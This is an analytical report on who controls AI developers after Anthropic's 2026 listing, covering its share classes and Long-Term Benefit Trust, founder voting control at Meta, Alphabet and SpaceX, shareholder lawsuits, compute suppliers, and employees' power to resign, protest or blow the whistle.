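### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The registration statement sets out five classes of common stock.

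| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in the company's value | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters; 49.9% of the vote in all | Yes | No end date |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
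| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None | With Class F |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders (one share) | General shareholder matters; 50.1% of the vote | None | After fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | None | No end date |

The Class F share is a supervoting share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. Ordinary supervoting shares lose voting power as a company issues new stock or a founder sells. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, the founders wanted the Class F share because they had split their holdings almost evenly, which left each with a modest stake. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7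 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. If the founders give away 80 per cent of their equity, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 per cent of Anthropic and still cast a majority of the votes.

Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote, and a majority decides how to vote the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* concludes that any four members therefore control the share. The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

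Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish a yearly list of the people who may use its unreleased models. Four founders oppose the idea. Every holder of Class A stock votes for it, including the other three founders and, though this is unlikely, the four opponents with their own Class A shares. The proposal still loses, by 50.1% to 49.9%. The trust has no vote on the proposal, and neither do Amazon and Google, which hold Class N shares.

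The pension fund then nominates a candidate for one of the three board seats the trust does not fill. Four founders prefer Daniela Amodei, and she wins by the same margin.

In the final case, a director moves to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The motion goes to the board, where the Class F share carries no vote. The trust's four directors can pass it by four votes to three, but only if they all support it, so Amodei would keep his job if he persuaded one of them. The trustees could then replace that director and the board could vote again, which is an advantage over a board whose members answer to nobody.

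With one of the trust's seats empty, as it was from May 2026 until at least October, Amodei's opponents could expect at best a three-to-three tie. His conflict of interest might be too obvious for him to break the tie, but he would not need to, because a tied motion fails. He would lose only if he or a director on his side did not vote.

Even if the board dismissed him as chief executive, he would remain a director for as long as the founders elected him, and he might keep his vote in Founder LLC. Under a September draft of the prospectus, a founder can lose membership by leaving, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A chief executive whom the board dismissed without proving misconduct would seem to meet none of these conditions unless he then chose to leave.

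### When the founders disagree or depart

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the votes of the founders' Class F share split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If a fraction *a* of the Class A votes supports a proposal, total support is 0.501*a* + 0.499*a* = *a*, so the Class A holders alone decide the matter.

The founders can rarely tie while there are seven of them, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. They could tie if someone abstained, or if one founder left and the remaining six split equally. Public shareholders can therefore benefit from a disagreement among the founders only if it ends in a tie.

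Control also becomes more concentrated as founders leave. A majority takes four of seven founders, three of five, or two of three. Two people could thus end up directing 50.1 per cent of the vote while owning hardly any of the company's shares. The 50.1 per cent share ends only once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. The September draft also counted founders' successors among those remaining, which could delay that end.

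After the Class F share lapses, the Class A holders can elect the three other directors on their own. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so only about a third of the seats will come up in any year. An investor who bought most of the Class A stock would need years to fill the seats open to shareholders, and would still face a majority chosen by the trust.

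The trust is therefore the strongest body in the company, and its power has no end date. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who does not support its mission, in which case directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. This looks like a weak defence against a determined owner, because a public purpose is easy to use as a pretext and the new owner could choose most of the directors.

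The trust may not reach this position soon. thezvi expects the founders' share to last until well after the time when Anthropic expects the singularity, a period of runaway AI progress. If so, the founders will hold their votes through the years when control of an AI developer matters most.

### Can investors overrule the trust?

Published accounts seem to disagree about whether stockholders can override the trust. AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinizes AI companies, argued in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end it. But loops reviewed Anthropic's certificate of incorporation in October and found no clause that would let other shareholders override the trust. The certificate allowed the Class T shares to become ordinary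 stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shares.

These accounts are compatible because they concern different documents. The certificate governs Anthropic's shares. A separate trust agreement governs the trust, and loops presumed that it contained the power to dissolve the trust. In early October that agreement was not public. A voting agreement that the trust seems to be party to, and that might require it to choose directors in particular ways, was not public either. So the absence of a dissolution power from the certificate did not prove that the trust was safe from investors, and outsiders could not learn from the certificate how large a supermajority investors would need.

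As thezvi reads the registration statement, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E stock, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares he or she has pledged to charity. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The argument in the paper that Fortune reported on, that the owners can remove a misguided guardian, predates this plan and no longer applies to outside investors acting alone.

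This also removes part of an older worry. If a supermajority of all stockholders could abolish the trust, a few very large ones, most obviously Amazon and Google, might together come close to doing so. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued each of their stakes at more than $100 billion, but Class N stock gives them no vote on general matters.

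The new worry is that the trust may be unable to make a decision hold. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, the founders could ask the staff to vote with them against the trust. The staff might then not need to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did to get Sam Altman back. Such a vote might be an orderly way to correct a mistake, but it would also favour whoever the staff liked, whether or not the trustees had good evidence against him.

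Tying votes to charitable pledges may soften this a little, because employees who have promised away their shares have less personal wealth at stake. But they still have a reason to want a high share price, because their charities would receive more.

### The criticisms

AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The trust has since appointed directors, and its appointees briefly made up a majority of the board. That answers part of the complaint, because critics could once doubt that Anthropic would let the trust get that far. But Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are prominent businessmen any company might welcome, so their appointments don't show what the trustees would do if the founders objected. Better evidence would be the trust removing a director the founders wanted to keep, or its directors outvoting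 the Amodeis on the board.

A defender can answer that the power to remove directors works best when nobody has to use it, because executives who know that the trust can replace four directors may listen to those directors more carefully. This is plausible, but it would leave little evidence, so a trust with this kind of influence would be hard to distinguish from one whose members always defer to management.

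The empty seats are harder to defend. loops thought that the trust should replace Kreps soon, and it is difficult to disagree. Finding a director with no conflicts takes time because so many qualified people in the industry own shares in one of the developers or sell to one. Still, the trustees could have appointed someone for a few months while they looked. Because they didn't act, they lost the majority that is the main reason the trust exists.

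The trustees' backgrounds also matter. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. None of the four sitting trustees became known for work on AI safety, though Anthropic lists it first among the fields in which it wants them to be expert. This is a serious gap for judging whether a model is dangerous. It is less serious for stopping a capture, because the trustees would mostly have to judge people: whether an executive is misleading the board, or whether a reorganization is meant to put somebody beyond its reach. One trustee, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, has some experience with such judgments, but he would still need someone to tell him if the usage records were incomplete.

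Secrecy makes all of this harder to assess. loops argued that Anthropic should publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, since its stated purpose is to benefit humanity and the public has an interest in knowing who controls its models. Private companies seldom publish such contracts, and they can have good reasons, such as investors' privacy. Those reasons are weaker for a trust meant to reassure the public. The registration statement has disclosed a good deal, including the founders' 50.1 per cent and the existence of Class E. Several of these details make the founders look more powerful than earlier descriptions of the trust suggested.

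Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board's nominating committee. Such a committee usually proposes candidates for the board, and Nasdaq normally requires its members to be independent of management. But Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the directors, and the trust is that holder at Anthropic. The trust's power to elect directors, which is meant to keep the board independent, therefore allows the company's president to help choose candidates. The trustees can ignore the committee and elect whomever they like to their four seats. In practice, though, part-time trustees may well consider the candidates the company proposes.

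The history of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's supports a different argument, that guardians whom nobody can remove may themselves do harm. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the sale agreement left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, and several American states' pension funds sold Unilever investments in response. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, and the independent board took Unilever to court. Unilever could not simply vote the independent directors out. Some people admired the directors' stand and others thought it reckless, but Unilever and the board had no good way to settle the dispute.

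The same objection applies to Anthropic's trustees, because they choose one another and shareholders cannot dismiss them. For now the founders and employees can overrule them, but that power and the Class E share will both end when the Class F share lapses. A majority of the trustees, who could be as few as three people, would then choose a majority of the board each time its seats came up, indefinitely. If they became negligent, or fell under the influence of a government or a rich friend, the main remedy would be a lawsuit to enforce the terms of the trust.

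The comparison is limited because the independent board at Ben & Jerry's could act on the brand's mission directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors, who have legal duties of their own. Making overseers easy to remove also has a drawback, since the people with the most reason to remove them are those they are supposed to restrain. But an independent trust needs oversight too, and Anthropic's plan provides less of it over time.

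### Do the trust and the founders check each other?

Anthropic's investors cannot replace its leadership, though they can still sell their shares or sue over a breach of duty. In its prospectus, the company warned that the structure could hinder an unwelcome merger or an attempt to remove directors, and that the interests of the trust and of Founder LLC might differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

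The formal powers of the trust and the founders are fairly balanced. The trustees can assemble a board that dismisses any founder from an executive post, and the Class F share can't prevent it. The founders hold three board seats and can appeal to the employees against the trust. Neither side can abolish the other by itself, a protection that a company with a single controlling founder lacks. The Straits Times observes that SpaceX's public listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, while Anthropic has spread it among seven people. An Anthropic chief executive who wanted to use the Class F vote for a private purpose would need the support of three colleagues, and any of the others could warn the trustees.

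It is less clear how far the two sides would use these powers against each other. The founders have stayed together for more than five years, and some have known one another for over a decade. This makes a conspiracy by one of them less likely to go unnoticed, but it also makes them less likely to suspect one another. The trustees left the chief executive with a casting vote for months, though they could have ended it with one appointment. If they had expected to restrain him, they would probably have acted sooner. But they may have had no reason for concern, in which case the delay is weak evidence of how they would act if they did.

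On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make his promise to resist business pressure more believable, because shareholders who want faster releases cannot vote him out. But those votes would also protect him if he broke the promise. Four directors would then have to act together against him, and the trustees would have to replace any who would not. If the founders then took his side, the outcome would depend on how Anthropic's employees voted.

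## Investors and founders with voting control

At Anthropic, four of the seven founders must agree before the founders can use their voting majority. Meta and SpaceX each have one person who holds a majority of the votes, and at Alphabet two people together hold a majority. Meta trains its own AI models, Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX took over Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026.

Other investors can try to restrain these founders by voting, withholding money or computing power, or suing. Their votes could stop a leader from filling the board with allies. Withholding money or computing power could stop a secret project that the company can't afford on its own. A lawsuit could reverse a deal that gives the company's best model to the leader's private business. Investors seldom do any of this for the public's sake, so it matters what they would want in return.

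### Who holds the votes

| Company | Who controls the votes | Share of the votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | About 61% | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members |
| Alphabet | Larry Page (27.4%) and Sergey Brin (25.3%), directors | 52.7% together | The board, but Page and Brin can replace its members if they agree |
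| SpaceX | Elon Musk, chief executive | 82.3% | Only the holders of Class B shares, most of which Musk owns |

Alphabet's figures date from April and come from its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Musk's comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed days before the company sold shares to the public in June. The figure assumes that the banks running the sale would use their whole option to buy extra shares, and SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirms that they did. Zuckerberg's is calculated from his votes and the total. *Meta AGM Results*, a blog post on Meta's May 2026 annual meeting, counts 3.42 billion votes as his, and the turnout in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) implies a total of about 5.62 billion.

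All three companies give the founders' Class B shares ten votes each and ordinary Class A shares one. Alphabet also pays staff with Class C shares, which carry no votes, so issuing more of them doesn't reduce the founders' control. Class B makes up 6.9 per cent of Alphabet's shares and 58.9 per cent of its votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company.

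Alphabet differs from the others because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, owns hardly any voting shares. The founders, Page and Brin, could help the board dismiss him, so their votes constrain him as well as giving them power. If the founders disagreed, their votes would nearly cancel out and the other shareholders would decide. Zuckerberg and Musk are each chief executive with voting control, and neither needs a partner's consent.

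### What a board can do when its chief executive elects it

Suppose the directors of a company like Meta learn that the founder has reserved its strongest unreleased model for his private use. They can demand the usage records, hire their own lawyers and refuse to approve any deal that needs their consent. They can also dismiss him as chief executive. But his voting control lets him replace them by the next annual meeting at the latest, and the new directors can reappoint him. The old board's best hope is to act before it is replaced, for instance by taking its evidence to the authorities. Directors who resign in protest may embarrass the founder, but he can then fill their seats.

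Under SpaceX's charter, only a vote of the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so the board cannot dismiss him even for a few weeks. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), the overseers of several funds objected that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk could lose his position only by voting against himself. SpaceX also uses Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. The company warned investors that some directors and key employees may have conflicts of interest because they also work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards.

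The charter also allows Musk to own businesses that compete with SpaceX, and to take opportunities that would suit SpaceX to those businesses instead. SpaceX's shareholders bought their shares on terms that permit this, though another company's board might call it disloyal.

Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026 shows how little a majority of shareholders other than Zuckerberg can do. A proposal asking the board to move to one vote per share received 1.31 billion votes in favour and 3.65 billion against, or 26.5 per cent support. *Meta AGM Results* recalculated the outcome without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming he had cast them all against. About 229 million of the remaining votes opposed the proposal and 85.2 per cent supported it.

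Even if the proposal had passed, it would only have asked Meta's board to act. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* contains one version, which asks the board to take "all practicable steps" towards equal votes and suggests phasing out the extra votes over about seven years. The directors owe their seats to Zuckerberg. One of them, John Elkann, won re-election at the same meeting with 82.7 per cent of the votes, but by the blog's calculation, only 44.6 per cent of the votes other than Zuckerberg's were for him.

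Alphabet's shareholders voted on a similar proposal a week later. It received 31.1 per cent of the votes, or an estimated 95.9 per cent excluding the Class B shares. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the estimate assumes that every Class B holder voted with the board. The true figure could be a little lower if some did not.

### Would other shareholders use the votes?

Outside shareholders want more power, but they have shown much less interest in using it to supervise AI. At Meta, a proposal for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, with 32.9 per cent support. At Alphabet, an investor's proposal to add oversight of AI to the duties of the board's audit committee won only an estimated 11.5 per cent of the votes outside Class B.

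These results are weak evidence of how the same shareholders would treat a leader they had caught misusing a model. The shareholders may have thought the proposals were badly drafted or unnecessary. Alphabet's board, for example, cited the Risk and Compliance Committee created in October 2025 when it opposed the audit committee proposal. But the votes do suggest that shareholders will not look for problems when profits are good.

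Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that large fund managers have incentives to seek short-term profits and pass that pressure on to the companies developing AI. The people whose savings they manage need steady growth over decades and also suffer, as citizens, when a company does harm. But executives who don't deliver returns quickly risk losing their jobs. On this account, investors with real voting power would want faster releases in return for their support, and might keep a leader who provided them.

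In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who had raised the issue at annual meetings, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Most shareholders would have sided with Mark Zuckerberg even if they had held more votes. In May of that year, a proposal to link executives' pay to improvements in child safety won only 11.1 per cent of the votes other than his.

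### Promises of independence at DeepMind and xAI

Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders later tried to negotiate a separate legal structure that would free their most sensitive research from Google's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the negotiations after years of talks. One idea was a legal form common among nonprofits, because the founders thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

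DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google owned it, covered its losses and supplied its computers. The only threat its founders could make was to leave. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

Independence might not have made capture less likely. Page, Brin and Alphabet's managers would have lost control over DeepMind's research, but Alphabet would also have lost the power to dismiss DeepMind's leaders. The benefit would have depended on who supervised those leaders afterwards, and whether the supervisors could do so without Google's money.

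Musk started xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. The change probably removed little real protection, since the form does little to restrain a company's leadership. The ease of the change is more worrying, because shareholders can vote to drop a public purpose, so it binds a controlling shareholder only as long as he wants it to. Outsiders learned of the change more than a year later, too late to object.

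### Suits by minority shareholders

Shareholders can still sue when a founder has enough votes to outvote them. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors or the controlling shareholder on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The investors behind such a suit usually want money returned to the company or changes to its board, and their lawyers want a fee. They therefore have good reason to sue a leader who sells a valuable model to his own business for too little, but less reason to sue one whose misconduct makes the shares more valuable.

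Shareholders can also sue directors who failed to watch for serious danger. This duty comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health care company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors are liable if they made no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

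For years almost every such suit failed. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Strine, then chief justice, wrote for the court that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. In 2021 a judge let a similar suit go ahead against Boeing's directors over two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft.

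The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer. If the board never asked who was using the strongest model inside the company, and someone used it to commit a crime, the directors would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's. Fear of a similar lawsuit might lead them to require regular reports on internal deployment, which would help them learn of an attempted capture in time.

The duty has two limits. Courts have mostly applied it to breaches of the law and have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging business risks, as Citigroup's shareholders found in 2009 when they sued over its losses on American mortgages. Shareholders may therefore have nothing to sue over if a leader slowly concentrates control by lawful means. The second limit is that a suit for damages comes after the harm. If the leader already controls systems that no court can switch off, a judgment against the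 directors won't restore anyone's power over him.

### Why these suits have become harder

In March 2025 Delaware changed its law to protect controlling shareholders who do business with their own companies. Suppose a founder wants his AI developer to rent computers from another company he owns. Previously, he could avoid a full review of the deal's fairness only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes had approved it. Now either approval is enough, except when the founder is buying out all the other shareholders. If he relies on the committee, its members may be directors he elected. They must have no personal stake in the deal and must act in good faith, but the law presumes that a director is independent if the board has found that he is independent under stock exchange rules.

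The change also limits the company records shareholders can inspect before they sue, generally to formal documents such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. Before the change, judges sometimes also ordered companies to hand over emails, which may be the only evidence of a private arrangement between a leader and a few engineers.

Supporters of the law said the old rules had become unpredictable and were driving companies out of Delaware. Investors challenged the law under the state's constitution in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, arguing that it took away powers that belong to the courts. The Delaware Supreme Court heard the case in November 2025 and upheld the law in 2026. Judges can still examine deals that neither independent directors nor other shareholders approved, and the law leaves the duty to monitor in place.

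Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has gone further. Since 2025 it has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the shares, alone or as a group, to bring a derivative suit. SpaceX adopted the full 3 per cent, which was worth about $53 billion at the price of its public offering. Because Musk owns over two-fifths of the company, shareholders suing him would need more than 5 per cent of everyone else's shares. A federal district court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX warned that others may still challenge it.

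Such a threshold prevents people with only a few shares from filing weak suits in the hope of a settlement. But few investors could meet SpaceX's on their own, and those who can are mostly large fund managers, who have reasons not to antagonize a company they must keep in their index funds. SpaceX's bylaws also prohibit class actions and jury trials, and send most disputes to a specialized Texas business court.

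To put a proposal to a vote at SpaceX, a shareholder must have held at least 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months, alone or as part of a group, and must ask the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes for support. Meta's shareholders were able to put on record that they wanted equal votes, but these requirements might keep such a proposal from reaching a meeting at SpaceX.

### Suppliers and the threat to withhold computing power

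Investors without votes may still control something the company needs. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which most developers rent or buy from a few companies. A supplier could in principle slow a captured developer's work within hours by ending service. It would not need a board seat or a court order, though it might be sued for breach of contract.

Investors' threat to withhold money is weakest against the companies where founders have the most votes. Alphabet designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, its operations brought in $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, and it spent $91.4 billion on buildings and equipment. Investors could therefore hardly slow it down by refusing to lend it money.

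SpaceX needed outside money. It lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and almost as much in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Its investors were therefore in an unusually good position to demand better terms before they bought shares. Fund overseers objected to the voting structure, but the offering still raised about $85.7 billion and left Musk's control intact. SpaceX now has wide discretion over how to spend that money.

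Anthropic depends more on other companies. In the filing that Axios described, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing power. SpaceX also owns xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, so Musk could harm a competitor by cutting it off. But SpaceX would lose about $15 billion a year, equal to four-fifths of its 2025 revenue, so it is unlikely to refuse service because it dislikes how Anthropic is governed.

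The same incentive affects suppliers that are also shareholders. Amazon and Google earn money from Anthropic's use of their computers and own large stakes in it, so they gain twice when it grows faster. In return for money or chips, such partners tend to want long contracts, early access to models and a share of the profits, and a leader bent on capture could offer them all of this. In 2023, Microsoft used its computing power and money to put pressure on OpenAI and help bring back its chief executive.

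Suppliers may also know too little to act. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using, but usually not whether those chips are training a commercial product or running a private project for the chief executive. Customers insist on this confidentiality, especially when the cloud company sells competing models. A developer that buys from several suppliers can move its work if one asks awkward questions.

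A developer's dependence on suppliers might still matter once someone else has discovered the capture. A court or government could enforce a decision against the developer by ordering its cloud company to cut off service. The company would have strong reasons to comply, even though it would probably not have acted on its own.

### The case for founder control

Strine's account of investors also supports letting founders outvote them. If large shareholders punish executives who give up short-term profits, a chief executive who delays a dangerous model may lose his job to someone less careful. A founder with a majority of the votes can delay the model and accept a lower share price. He can also prevent a rich investor or a foreign government from taking control of the company by buying enough shares to install its own candidate.

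Anthropic has already made decisions of this kind. According to the Reuters report, the company said in its draft prospectus that it had declined to build image and video generators to save its computing power for research and safety. It had also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually strong in cybersecurity. Both decisions gave up revenue, and shareholders who wanted quick returns might have opposed them. But Anthropic made them before its founders had their special share, so while they show that leaders sometimes choose caution, they don't show that leaders need a voting majority to protect that choice.

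A founder's voting majority would also keep him in office if he dismissed the safety team or gave himself sole access to a model too dangerous to release. Investors can't know whether a founder will use his control this way, and he may change over the decades that supervoting shares can last. Meta's outside shareholders have asked for a seven-year limit, but that may be too long if AI systems can replace most of a developer's staff sooner.

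A founder who wants only to protect safety decisions doesn't need to choose the whole board. The company could give him, or a trust, a veto over releasing a model and let the other shareholders elect the directors. This would stop investors from forcing the release of a dangerous model, while leaving him unable to dismiss directors who ask how he is using the model himself. The directors could still replace him as chief executive for being too cautious, so the veto would have to survive his dismissal. Founders may reasonably fear that directors would find a way around the veto, but careful drafting is a better answer than letting one person choose everyone who oversees him.

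## Staff as a check, and what happens when AI does their work

A founder with a majority of the votes can replace every director, but he can't train a model by himself. He needs engineers to run the training, researchers to decide what to try next and security staff to guard the finished model. Any of these people can leave, join a protest or tell someone outside the company what they have seen. Their power to restrain him depends on how much he needs them, and AI systems have begun to do their work.

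### Leaving

Employees with rare skills can hurt a leader most by resigning, and resigning is easier for them when a rival is ready to hire them. Both conditions hold for experienced AI researchers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Dario Amodei's account of using this to influence other developers. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to seem a good fit may cite a practice that didn't affect their decision.

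This pressure works only on practices that candidates can see, so a chief executive's private project that only five engineers know about would not deter them. Leaving also removes critics from the company. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, OpenAI gained a rival, but its leadership no longer faced them as internal opponents. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that if leaving is easy, the people who care most about an organization's decline tend to go first, and those who stay protest less effectively without them.

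AI developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, only after a period of service, which discourages people from leaving. At Anthropic vesting takes at least six months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon resigned in September 2026 after four months there, before any of his shares had vested, so he gave them up. An engineer with several years' worth of unvested shares would lose more, whether she resigned in protest or was dismissed. Anthropic's listing has made vested shares easier to sell, however, so long-serving staff may now be able to afford to resign on principle.

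### Protesting together

One engineer's refusal rarely stops a project, because a colleague can take over. A joint refusal can stop it if enough people know the facts and each expects the others to join in. But staff who are loyal to a leader can also be the leader's best defence against other overseers. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees, with jobs at Microsoft waiting for them, acted together to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

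On 28 July 2026 employees of several developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress deliberately.

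The list of signatures grew quickly, from 1,134 on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) to 1,224 a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison).

The list is less impressive as a protest because its signers include many of the people staff would be protesting against, among them Amodei, at least three of his fellow founders at Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

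Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement. Anthropic told CNN it was "glad to see broad agreement" on the need for such tools (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In its endorsement, which thezvi reproduces, OpenAI referred to a need to slow down "at some point in the future". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published.

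Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They addressed the government instead of their employers because, they argued, competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. The government may well be the right audience for that problem, but this choice makes the statement hardly evidence about whether staff can restrain their own leaders.

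The anonymous signatures are more informative. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from a statement that made no demands of their employers. Some will have had private reasons, such as fear of harassment or visa concerns, and some may not have known that their company would endorse it. Still, presumably fewer people would put their names to a letter accusing a chief executive of misusing a model.

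John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Staff who once worried in private now know that over a thousand of their peers share their concern, which could make a later protest easier to organize.

The immediate effects were political. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. In a letter dated 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws urged developers to work together on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). But OpenAI attributed its own pauses that summer to security incidents and new capabilities, not to the statement, and none of these responses gave employees any power over their companies.

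An earlier letter came closer to a confrontation. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies had urged their leaders to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused.

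Those employees were asking their leaders to hold out against a government, so their letter is relevant to capture from outside. They also organized across two competing companies. This matters because a leader can tell objectors that a rival will accept the contract anyway, but that excuse is weaker if the rival's engineers are refusing too.

### Telling outsiders

Disclosure can work even if only one person comes forward, and that person doesn't need rare skills or a job offer. They do need to know what is happening and to tell someone with the authority to act on it. A leader therefore has good reason to deter staff from talking.

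Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares that had already vested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) retells the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story, but the law had offered him little protection.

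If everyone had signed, the board and the public might never have heard from the former employees best placed to warn them. The arrangement ended because one person risked a fortune, and oversight should not depend on someone doing that. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

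Dropping the contract terms did not remove the fear of dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her objections were not a reason for the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is a warning to everyone still at the company, since almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

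Coxon's resignation shows how much attention a single employee can command. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

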